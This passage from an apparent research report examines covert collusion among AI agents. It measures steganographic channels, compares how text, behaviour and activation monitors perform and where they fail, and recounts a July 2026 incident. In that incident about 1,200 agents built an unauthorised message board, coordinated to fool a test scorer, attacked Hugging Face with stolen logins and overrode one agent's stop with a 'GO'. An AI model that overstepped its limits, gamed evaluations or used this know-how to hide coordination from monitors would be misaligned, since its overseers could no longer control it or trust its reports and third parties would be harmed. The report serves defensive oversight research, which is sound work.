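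Agents that have to exchange messages to agree on a code can't hide those messages, because they don't have the code yet. Copies of one model might avoid this problem by all thinking of the same code. Motwani and colleagues tested this by separately asking copies of GPT-4 to name a scheme. The copies named the same simple scheme 56% of the time, but the same complex scheme only 16% of the time. A developer with the same model could also ask it to name a scheme, and might learn which one the copies would use.

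Dineen and colleagues found that copies of Sol tended to match four secret values to four sentences about the weather in the same order. When the sender used that order, a new receiver could read every value without practice. But when the sentences were about inspections, relying on such shared expectations gave no clear advantage over a simple guessing strategy that didn't use them.

Agents working for different people may also have to find out who is willing to collude. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) placed three, five or seven agents in a simulated workplace chat. Two were schemers, who had to identify each other within 15 rounds while everyone discussed a payment project. The schemers did not know whether there were any others, or how many. The other agents were told to report anything suspicious, but never reported anyone.

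| Agents in the chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | GPT-5.1, with advice | Two random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 43% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 83% | 13% | 6% |
| 7 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Claude and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without "advice", meaning general guidance on how to signal without being obvious. The agents' private notes suggest that Claude often held back because of the risk of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to move first. So Claude had the ability but did not use it until it received advice.

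Monitors caught between 17% and 45% of Gemini's successful identifications when the researchers allowed them to flag 5% of innocent agents. In a related game, Kaushik and colleagues found that the monitor usually recognised a vague invitation to collude, but punished it less than an open one because the sender could deny it. Better detection wouldn't fix that, because the monitor already suspected collusion but lacked proof.

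Gemini also succeeded about half as often with seven agents as with three, even though it needed to find only one partner. The colluding agents in these experiments had no prior contact, but copies that one instance had launched for a common plan could start with a list of members and an agreed code.

### How much gets through

The hidden messages in these experiments are short. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained models to hide four arbitrary characters in each reply, which is the largest fixed amount. The sizes below are rough, and two depend on assumptions about how many words or phrases the receiver had to choose between.

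| Study | Hidden content | Approximate size | Instructions and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | One secret word | 12 bits, if it is one of 4,000 words | Told to hide it; overseer present |
| Karpov | Eight single digits in equal steps | Under 3 bits | Told to hide them and given the rule; monitor present |
| Tailor and colleagues | A phrase of up to 20 characters | Perhaps 20 to 30 bits | Told to hide it and given the rule; recovery scored without a monitor |
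| Dineen and colleagues | One of four connections | 2 bits | Told not to reveal it; monitor present |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Which of six colleagues is a partner | 2.6 bits | Told to find a partner, but not how; monitor present |
| *Now You (Still) See Me* | Four arbitrary characters | 26 bits | Trained to hide them |

Most of these channels could carry Copy 212's one-bit warning that the password had failed. At two bits per message, Sol would need 40 messages to send the 79-bit replacement. If each message has a 98.8% chance of arriving correctly and errors are independent, the whole password would arrive intact only about 62% of the time, though a few extra messages for checking could fix that. An order nobody had anticipated, written as a 100-character sentence, might contain around 100 bits and take 50 messages.

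Sol's code was also specific to one pair of agents. If Copy 212 had to practise for 60 rounds with each of the other 299 copies, it would need almost 18,000 exchanges before it could reliably send messages to them all. It might need fewer, because Sol's receiver still did well with only the latest eight rounds in its history, so one trained copy could pass a short record to the rest. But a monitor could find that record. The practice also depended on quick feedback about whether each guess was right, which copies on separate servers might not get.

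None of these figures sets an upper limit on what agents could do. Dineen and colleagues offered only four possible values, so their agents could send at most two bits at a time, however capable they were. Running a plan would also require much more than any of these tests did, because copies would have to assign work, confirm that orders had arrived and correct mistakes through the hidden channel. The researchers measured only single messages, choices or introductions, so their results don't show how well agents could do those other tasks.

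Training has the largest effect on how many replies a hidden message takes. A model trained to hide four characters in each reply could send the 12-character password in three replies. This training requires access to the model's weights and enough computing power. An instance that only writes text inside a developer's systems doesn't have these, but instances running stolen weights on their own servers might.

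## Detectors tested on groups of AI agents

In most of the experiments on secret collusion, the monitor was a language model that read the agents' messages, and it often missed what they were hiding. Defenders may have other evidence. A detector can compare what different agents do, and check whether one agent's messages predict another's actions better than their task would explain. It can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally, which might differ between an agent that is hiding something and one that isn't.

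What a defender can use depends mostly on who runs the agents:

| Defender | Message text | Actions and timing | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for instances on its own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform hosting agents on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the agents it hosts |
| Company whose agents use a closed model over the internet | Its own agents' text | Its own agents' actions | No |
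| Marketplace whose users bring their own agents | Only what passes through the marketplace | Only what happens there | No |
| Network operator | Usually not, because of encryption | Timing and volume only | No |

A defender outside the developer's systems can usually see only text and behaviour, and often only part of each. Detectors score highest when they use activations, which fewer defenders can see than text or behaviour.

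Most studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random guilty case a higher score than a random innocent one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

### What the text contains

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) measured how much a monitor could learn from what agents say in public. They simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a worse one. In 1,000 runs, at least one member had private instructions to push the worse option through without drawing attention.

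In 57% of these runs, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. To estimate the most a monitor could learn from the agents' public positions, Mohsin and Rahman had a second model label which option each message favoured, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent runs, the classifier caught only 5% of the attempts. Two language models that read the whole discussion caught 10% and 25%. Many of these silent attempts failed, though. Of the successful attempts, only 19% were silent, so the 57% figure overstates the share of harmful attempts that a text monitor would miss.

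The two language models had an AUROC of 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 when the vote was included. A rule that flagged any run containing a vote for the worse option scored 0.990, but it can't detect anything until the committee has voted. A high score on a test that includes the outcome is therefore weak evidence that a detector could prevent that outcome.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* tests a harder case, in which the text contains no argument to find. A small open-weight model read incident records and told a second agent which of 16 routes to use. Each record also held one private bit that the second agent did not need. In the dishonest version, the model produced 16 ordinary replies and sent one from which the second agent could work out the bit. The second agent got the bit right in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy fell from 98.9% to 98.6%.

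Monitors that looked for odd structure, unusual characters or improbable wording did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50. A monitor that knew the sender's selection rule reached 0.645 on a single message and 0.972 when it combined 16 messages. When a more careful sender kept the overall mix of messages the same, that monitor's AUROC fell to 0.540.

The paper also proves that, in the balanced case, this kind of selection is harder to notice when honest messages reveal less about the private fact. The monitor can only see a shift in how often each message appears, and that shift is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal.

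Restricting the messages worked better than monitoring them. When the researchers replaced each message with the standard name of the route it specified, the recipient made the same decision every time, and each message could leak at most 0.028 bits about the private fact, according to the paper's bound. This works for choosing a route, but agents that write code or negotiate contracts can't reduce their messages to one of 16 names.

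### What the agents do

Ghanem designed a detector for defenders who can't see inside anyone's model, such as the operator of the procurement auction with colluding suppliers. It combines five signals:

- how much an agent's output reveals about the outcome, such as who wins, over many rounds;
- whether the pattern disappears when the detector shuffles which agent did what;
- how far the wording departs from normal text for that task;
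- the timing of messages and actions;
- the order and content of the agents' tool calls.

Suppose a phrase in supplier A's bids tends to appear in rounds that supplier B wins. The detector reassigns the bids to suppliers at random many times and counts how often the reassigned bids show a link as strong as the real one. If they almost never do, the link probably isn't a coincidence. Even then, the suppliers may not be communicating. A rise in the price of steel could change both A's wording and B's chances of winning, so the operator also has to know what the suppliers were reacting to.

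It is unclear how well this method works, because Ghanem labels all the numbers in his results tables as illustrative placeholders for future experiments. His theoretical limit on detection doesn't depend on those numbers, and is the same bound that applies to the warden in the prisoners' problem. With a divergence of 0.005 nats and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. If a defender sees only a quarter of the messages, the divergence also drops to about a quarter, and the limit falls to 3.5%. The defender would have to watch for about four times as long to make up for the missing messages.

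*Colosseum* compares the agents' actions with what a cooperative group would have done. Its test tasks include assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients, and each possible combination of choices has a known score. If the group would normally score 100 but actually scores 88, the loss is 12. The auditor can then check whether two of the agents benefited from that loss, and separately use a language model to judge whether their conversation looks collusive.

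The two checks can give different results. The researchers found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then often choose actions that aren't collusive. A monitor that only read the conversation would wrongly flag those actions as collusive, while one that only measured actions would miss a plan that failed this time and might work later.

Measuring losses has two drawbacks. The auditor has to know what honest agents would have achieved, which is easy in a designed puzzle but hard in a real company. The method is also weaker, as Ghanem points out, when agents communicate a little but leave the outcome mostly unchanged. Copy 212's warning about the password could be such a case, since it would prevent failed logins but might not affect any score a defender tracks.

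### What the activations reveal

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes, small classifiers trained on activations. They ran each of 50 four-agent committee scenarios twice, once with two agents secretly colluding and once with all four honest. From the colluding runs, they found the direction in the activations that best separated colluders from honest agents. The probe scores each new agent by how far its activations lie in that direction.

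They tried five ways of judging a whole group. One takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the rest, so scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0 give 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. This method relies on knowing that there are two colluders.

The researchers then tested the probes on blackjack, which was not in the probes' training data. One player counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through table talk, using a code they had agreed on privately. Claude models reading the transcripts couldn't tell these games from honest ones without examples of the kind of code used. When Claude Sonnet instead got a few examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. On each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining the probe scores had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

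This is better than one would expect for a code the probes had never seen. But no single method was best everywhere, and the researchers picked the best one for each model after seeing the results, whereas a defender has to choose in advance. The test also included only 20 honest runs, so a single false alarm would mean a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Mohsin and Rahman raise a more basic objection. Every colluder in the training data had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions. To test this, they added agents that received the same instructions and refused to follow them. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, from its description. Their version flagged 88% of the colluders and 85%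 of the refusers.

A new probe trained on data that included refusers separated them from colluders perfectly, but the refusers' prompts also contained a sentence saying they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions, that sentence and the private messages, and ran the same public statements through the model again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They acknowledge that these inputs were unlike the probe's training data, which could explain some of the drop.

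They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join. This probe can't rely on the instructions, and its AUROC was still 0.73 when the instructions were removed, so the activations contain some information about the agent's decision. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had been coordinating in private for a legitimate reason.

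These are the results on the committee task before the vote:

| Detector | Evidence | AUROC | Attempts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of public positions | Text | 0.68 | 5% |
| Language model (Qwen3-14B) | Text | 0.67 | 10% |
| Language model (Mistral-Small-24B) | Text | 0.67 | 25% |
| Probe trained on Rose and colleagues' data | Activations | 0.76 | 7% |
| Same recipe, trained on the new runs | Activations | 0.78 | 6% |
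| Probe trained on free choices | Activations | 0.91 | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | Activations | 0.99 | 86% |

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, for example if an outsider has slipped them into an agent's input. A developer who can read the prompts might find the instructions directly, but rogue instances pursuing their own aims may have none. Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave every agent an honest prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from agents with honest training almost perfectly (0.995). At its original threshold, it flagged every guilty run but also 21% to 28% of the innocent ones. The probe trained on free choices had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the guilty runs. This test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have reacted to traces of the training text instead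 of to a goal.

### When agents exchange internal states

Agents can also communicate without text, by passing some of their internal numbers directly into another model. This is faster than writing, so agents may do it for innocent reasons, but nothing appears in the transcript. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a platform that hosts such agents and tested it on simulated auctions in which some bidders conspired to keep prices low.

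The monitor makes three checks in order. It first measures how unusual the transmitted state is compared with innocent ones. It then tests whether the state changed the recipient's bid by comparing the auction with an otherwise identical one in which the state never arrived. Finally, it breaks the state down into simpler features and looks for ones that are rare or absent in innocent communication. The first and third checks learn only from innocent examples, so the monitor doesn't need examples of attacks.

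The monitor's average AUROC across four small models was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different models. Both averages include open collusion in text among the positive cases, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects the hidden channel alone. In markets of 25 to 100 bidders, where only use of the hidden channel counted as positive, the AUROC was at least 0.917.

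In those larger markets, nearly all of this came from the second check. It scored 1.000 by itself in every setting, while the other two checks scored between 0.5 and 0.667. The monitor therefore depends on a copy of the same auction without the suspicious state, and only a defender who can rerun the agents can produce one.

The task was also fairly easy. The conspirators used one fixed code, and the recipient's prompt included a notice that a private signal was coming. Even with 100 bidders, the monitor had only 10 or 20 transmissions to check, because only scheduled pairs of conspirators used the channel.

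### A hundred covert exchanges in a million

These tests contain roughly similar numbers of covert and innocent cases, but in real traffic almost everything is innocent. Suppose agents on a platform have 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are covert. A detector that catches 99% of covert exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about 1% of its alarms are real, and somebody has to check more than 10,000 a day to find them.

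No detector in the table above is that good. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probe trained with refusers caught 70% of attempts. If it did equally well on single exchanges, it would raise 70 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 6.5% of its alarms would be real.

AUROC barely reflects this problem. In the table, a language model with an AUROC of 0.67 catches four times as many attempts as a probe with 0.78. This can happen because AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that flag half of all innocent cases, while a busy defender can use only the strictest ones.

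The false-positive rate can also change when a detector moves to a new task. Mohsin and Rahman transferred a probe between the committee discussions and a simulated code review without adjusting its threshold. The false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other, which would mean 25,000 or 40,000 false alarms a day on the platform. They suggest resetting the threshold on honest traffic from the new task. This doesn't require examples of collusion, but the defender must know that the traffic is honest.

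### Pooling evidence over messages

A defender can do much better by judging pairs of agents instead of single exchanges. Suppose the million exchanges come from 50,000 pairs with 20 exchanges each, and five of those pairs produce all 100 covert exchanges. The defender uses the same 99% detector but investigates only pairs with at least five alarms in a day. All five covert pairs will almost certainly qualify. If errors are independent, an innocent pair has about a 1.4 in a million chance of qualifying, so the defender will investigate an innocent pair about once every two weeks.

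The improvement depends on that independence. Two innocent agents doing unusual work may set off the detector every time they communicate, as the honest coordinators set off the free-choice probe. If one innocent pair in a thousand does this, there are 50 false alarms a day alongside the five real ones. That is still far fewer than 9,999, but collecting more messages won't remove them.

Pooling also works less well when the covert exchanges are spread across many pairs. If 100 pairs each have one covert exchange among their 20, hardly any will reach five alarms. Lowering the threshold to two alarms flags about 17 of them, but also more than 800 innocent pairs. The defender would have to work out which pairs belong together and pool the evidence from the whole group.

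Unless its messages perfectly imitate ordinary ones, a group that coordinates more is easier to detect. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, each message carries one private bit. Over such a channel, Copy 212's one-bit warning takes one message, on which even a monitor that knows the selection rule has an AUROC of only 0.645. The 79-bit replacement password takes 79 messages, about five times as many as the monitor needed to reach 0.972.

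A monitor that checks again after each message must account for the repeated checks, or most innocent pairs will eventually look suspicious by chance. As a general solution, Rose and colleagues describe a running score, like BotSniffer's, that is multiplied after each message by a number that averages at most 1 for innocent agents. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches 1,000, an innocent pair has at most a 0.1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitor runs. Among 50,000 innocent pairs, that means an average of at most 50 false alarms over the whole monitoring period. These limits hold only if the monitor's model of innocent behaviour is accurate.

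The monitor also has to keep the score between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, examined 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark testing threats that build up over several sessions. Ghanem lists detecting covert messages spread over several sessions as an open problem. He suggests linking records through stable agent identifiers, which outside defenders may not have if the instances keep changing accounts.

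### Pooling evidence over agents

When nobody knows how many agents are colluding, the defender has to search for the suspicious group. Mohsin and Rahman do this with a scan statistic, a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. For each possible group of suspects *C*, it compares the group's average score with everyone else's:

*S* = (average of *C* − average of the rest) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|rest|)

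Here |*C*| is the number of suspects and |rest| the number of other agents. The denominator corrects for the larger chance variation in averages over few agents. Suppose that five agents have scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1. Suspecting only the first gives *S* = 1.55/1.12 = 1.39. Suspecting the first two gives 1.9/0.91 = 2.08, and adding the third reduces it to 1.48. The scan therefore selects the first two. For any group size, the group with the highest *S* consists of the agents with the highest scores, so a defender with 300 agents has to compare only 299 groups.

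In the committee test, this method identified exactly which agents were colluding without being given the number of colluders. As Mohsin and Rahman say, this mostly means that it found the agents with secret instructions.

The scan needs some honest agents for comparison. If all 300 copies are working to a common plan, their scores may be equally high, so none would stand out. The defender would then need a record of how the same model behaves when it is honest. A developer could make one, but an outside defender who doesn't know which model the copies are running may not be able to.

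### Colluders who know about the detector

In nearly all of these tests, the colluders don't try to evade the specific detector being used. In one exception, Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor could see their messages and internal states. With the same probe and threshold, detection fell from 87% of collusion attempts to 71%, and to 55% when the colluders' prompts also told them to evade the monitor. False alarms fell to almost zero. The main effect of the warnings was to lower all agents' scores, so lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost detection.

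That is fairly encouraging for a developer with access to activations, but a prompt is a weak form of adaptation. Mohsin and Rahman leave tests on agents trained to beat the probe to future work. Ghanem's planned experiments include colluders that revise their code whenever the detector catches them, but he has not yet reported measurements.

The colluders in most of these tests also acted on instructions or training from the researchers. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to other groups' simulations, in which collusion emerged without instructions, and found that the probes transferred only partially. They acknowledge that probes trained on instructed collusion may miss some signs of spontaneous collusion. In one of these simulations, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a text monitor would also have had little to detect.

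Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on a different set of uninstructed episodes, from a study by Shi and colleagues, and it did no better than guessing. A classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same episodes because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

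## The July 2026 message board: what 1,200 agents told each other

In July 2026, outside any collusion experiment, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages through a channel that nobody had asked them to build. The incident shows what AI copies tell each other when they can communicate freely, but not how well they can hide messages, because they wrote in readable text.

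The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve secret data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some agents ran for days. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and no permitted way to contact the others.

Many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate the intended flaw is useless in 30% to 40% of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. So most of the agents on the board shared the problem of how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly.

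### How the board began

The sandboxes all installed software from the same copy of Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory didn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of what other agents had fetched.

Agents had passed notes through Artifactory before. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that, during a training run on 12 May, needed a database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own. OpenAI had given them shared login details for Artifactory, so they didn't have to break in. After an outage, the company rebuilt Artifactory in early July, which erased the notes.

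A new board appeared on 8 July. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had noticed that it could create folders in part of Artifactory. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that a folder's name could carry a message and posted a short request for ideas. Other agents found the folder and quickly worked out how to reply. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953.

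Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the agents as re-creating a board that OpenAI had deleted. The agents of 8 July were new runs and the old messages were gone, so they were not returning to a board they remembered. But OpenAI says it had trained their model while the earlier board existed, so the model may have learned in training to look for such a channel.

Other agents had started a board earlier the same day, about five hours before PHASEONE10841's, in a different part of Artifactory that PHASEONE10841 didn't know they were using. Copies of the model had the same general idea but acted on it in different places. They could still find each other by looking around, because the messages were in the open. The agents also began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list that their usual tool displayed.

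### What the messages were for

By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent about 63,000 messages, or roughly 53 per agent over five days. They also shared files. Wijk and colleagues identified nearly 6,000 of them, about 5,200 of which date from those five days. They sorted the other messages by type:

| Type | Number, 7–13 July | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% | Answering questions, sharing findings, raising alarms |
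| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% | Asking for help, files or a second opinion |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% | Reporting what had worked or failed, offering to share it |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% | Claiming or assigning work, pausing, approving or vetoing actions |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% | Reports posted by scripts, for example when a sandbox restarted |

The figure of 63,000 matches the sum of the first three rows. Adding the other two gives about 70,000 messages, or 59 per agent.

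The sorting is approximate because it relied mostly on how a message began. It probably undercounts orders, since at least one work assignment that Wijk and colleagues quote begins with the code for a reply, which their rules count as information.

At least 24,778 messages were replies addressed to or from a particular agent. In one exchange, an agent asked another to share an attack that it thought would help with its own task. The second agent said it had been working on different software, but offered to review the first agent's work and listed what it would need to see.

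The files, mostly compressed archives, contained programs, notes and research results. A folder name can hold only a limited amount of text, so the agents split each file into pieces, about 180 on average, and posted them separately. These pieces made up almost nine-tenths of the entries on the board.

Pooling results helped the agents correct some mistakes. Their sandboxes occasionally restarted, and they wanted to know why, because a restart might help them cheat. An early theory was that memory shortages caused the restarts, but agents dropped it when others reported restarts without any shortage. One agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts from very little data and told others to prepare for it. Other agents soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong.

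The agents failed to correct one important mistake. After reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had found a general way to work out the flags within four hours, and they could have submitted them immediately. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face began largely as a search for clues about it. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so none could tell the others that it had passed.

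Wijk and colleagues weighted each message by how much it changed what its readers did, and found that influence was highly concentrated in a small share of the messages. The most influential message was a bundle of code that an agent posted on the afternoon of 9 July. A group trying to stay hidden might therefore manage with far fewer messages than these agents sent, if its members could tell in advance which ones would matter.

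### Who gave the orders

A newer agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board about ten hours after it began. The newer agent had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It asked for its predecessor's notes, and PHASEONE10841 posted an encoded file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newer agent then became the board's most prominent coordinator.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, falling from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator, so the true share could plausibly be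 anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

So one agent could influence a large part of the group without running it. Other agents sent about 90% of the assignments, and this agent wasn't among the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

Most agents also joined that attack without being ordered to. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives. Only 25 were labelled as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, while 97 were labelled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Most agents apparently only needed to learn that a way in existed. This is what Shapiro's model predicts when the leader and the operative want the same thing.

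At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, probably because an outside process shut them down. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI analyst had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and activity fell sharply. This accident was only a partial test of how much the coordinators mattered, because so many ordinary participants had also stopped that the fall can't be put down to the loss of the coordinators. The next day, another agent, CDA23, was coordinating much of what remained, so agents could at least take over the role without anyone appointing them.

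### Holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and stolen accounts and often got in each other's way, so they developed a small set of rules to prevent this. An agent could become the "owner" of a shared resource, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or announce a plan and go ahead unless somebody posted VETO.

The rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a team member called B was responsible for a file the team had put in a shared location. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Another member, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D and said it would now leave the file alone.

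Some agents also held back when others objected or asked them to wait. One had found email login details on a hacked machine and considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person instead of a machine, and the first agent dropped the idea. OpenAI also reports that during the attack itself, an agent that had gained control of several Hugging Face servers asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, and others waited.

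In other cases the rules failed or were only a formality. One agent announced a fairly risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept flooding a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

Agents could also treat the board's rules as a substitute for the operators' rules. One had obtained login details for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to test them because there was no HOLD on them. OpenAI describes another case, in which an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline.

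Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the investigators' analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Sol was also one of the two models on the board. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied to protect copies of themselves, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

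### Mailboxes, names and signatures

The agents had to invent their conventions as they went along. By the evening of 9 July, the board's main list had become too long to read easily, and one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it. It announced the mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It tried to write to a colleague's mailbox, found that there wasn't one, and posted to the main list as usual. Over the next day or so, other agents noticed mailboxes and copied them, and by 13 July agents had posted about 19,500 messages that used them.

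Copies of one model may invent the same solution independently, but a convention works only once other agents know about it. Here, agents could learn the convention by looking at an existing mailbox.

Names caused more serious trouble. Agents chose their own, often based on their task number, so agents with the same task could have almost identical names, such as 23619B and 23619E. Anyone with write access to the board could post under any name. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action it hadn't intended. Another agent worried that someone might be forging messages.

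CDA23 and others responded with digital signatures. An agent posts a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature is genuine. Nineteen agents posted public keys between 07:33 and 09:51 that morning, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from CDA23. Some agents mainly signed important messages, such as permission to go ahead.

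The signatures proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name with a key, and agents didn't always check them. One agent considered verifying the signature on a message, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

For more than four days before that, a defender who had found the board could have posted false orders, or a false HOLD, under any agent's name. Schroeder de Witt warns that agents can defeat this tactic by authenticating their messages. That is correct in principle, but these agents began signing messages only after a mix-up of their own, and signed fewer than 1% of the total. Later groups may start sooner. Wijk and colleagues found that a new set of agents discovered the board after 13 July, adopted the signing scheme from the old messages, and signed many more of their own.

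### Did the copies act as one?

The agents behaved as though they had common interests. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and called the others "peers" or a "collective". Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding, where an agent uses other agents' work while pursuing only its own task, and didn't notice any.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would produce information for everyone else. The coordinator had others recruit volunteers for these experiments from among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. KAM1196A agreed to run one, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could help hundreds. KAM1196A decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

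That argument makes the sacrifice less impressive. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. Agents with more to lose were sometimes less generous. For example, the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment set it up on itself, decided that the risk to its own task was too high, and removed it minutes before submitting its answer. The agents' preferences therefore differed slightly, and they sometimes had to persuade each other.

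It is hard to attribute this cooperation to identical weights. The agents had a practical reason to help each other, since a general way to fool the scorer would have let all of them pass. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model, but the rest were instances of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. And only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board. Many of the others presumably had solvable tasks or smaller budgets, but their absence shows that copies of a model don't automatically form a group.

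Training may also explain much of the unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models on some tasks in which agents delegate work and communicate with each other, and it thinks the behaviour began as a generalisation from this training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents shared data without authorisation more often as training went on. A model without such training might behave differently.

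However united the agents were, they still had to tell each other things, because sharing weights did not give one agent another's memories. PHASEONE10841 and its successor ran on the same model and had the same task, but the successor needed the notes to avoid repeating hours of work. Wijk and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which an agent lost its recent memory when its sandbox restarted, then found messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending.

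The agents also faced a version of Copy 212's problem. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent found that a stolen login had stopped working and posted a notice that this line of work was no longer viable. Another got an error from a service it had been using, guessed that traffic had overloaded it, and decided to wait. Without a message, agents facing the same kind of failure could interpret it differently.

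Agents with identical aims would still have needed most of the messages on this board. They could have dropped the messages that keep members in line, but there were very few of those. Ninety percent of the messages were questions, information and results, and many of the holds and vetoes were meant to stop well-meaning agents from interfering with each other's work.

### Messages in plain sight

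The board's messages were in terse, heavily abbreviated English, which Wijk and colleagues could read once they knew the context. When one agent first found the board, its reasoning called it a "covert mailbox". In this report's terms, though, the board was an unsanctioned channel that its users did little to hide.

The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people. In the clearest cases Wijk and colleagues found, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. These findings depend on the agents' written reasoning and on the AI analysts that searched it, so there may have been stronger cases that nobody found.

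The agents weren't worried about being caught talking, so the number of messages they sent is a poor guide to how many they needed. In Shapiro's model, a sender who sees no risk in communicating shares everything that could help. One agent did consider keeping a new method off the board, in case a rush of other agents led the service's owners to fix the weakness. That is an example of the security-control tradeoff, but an isolated one.

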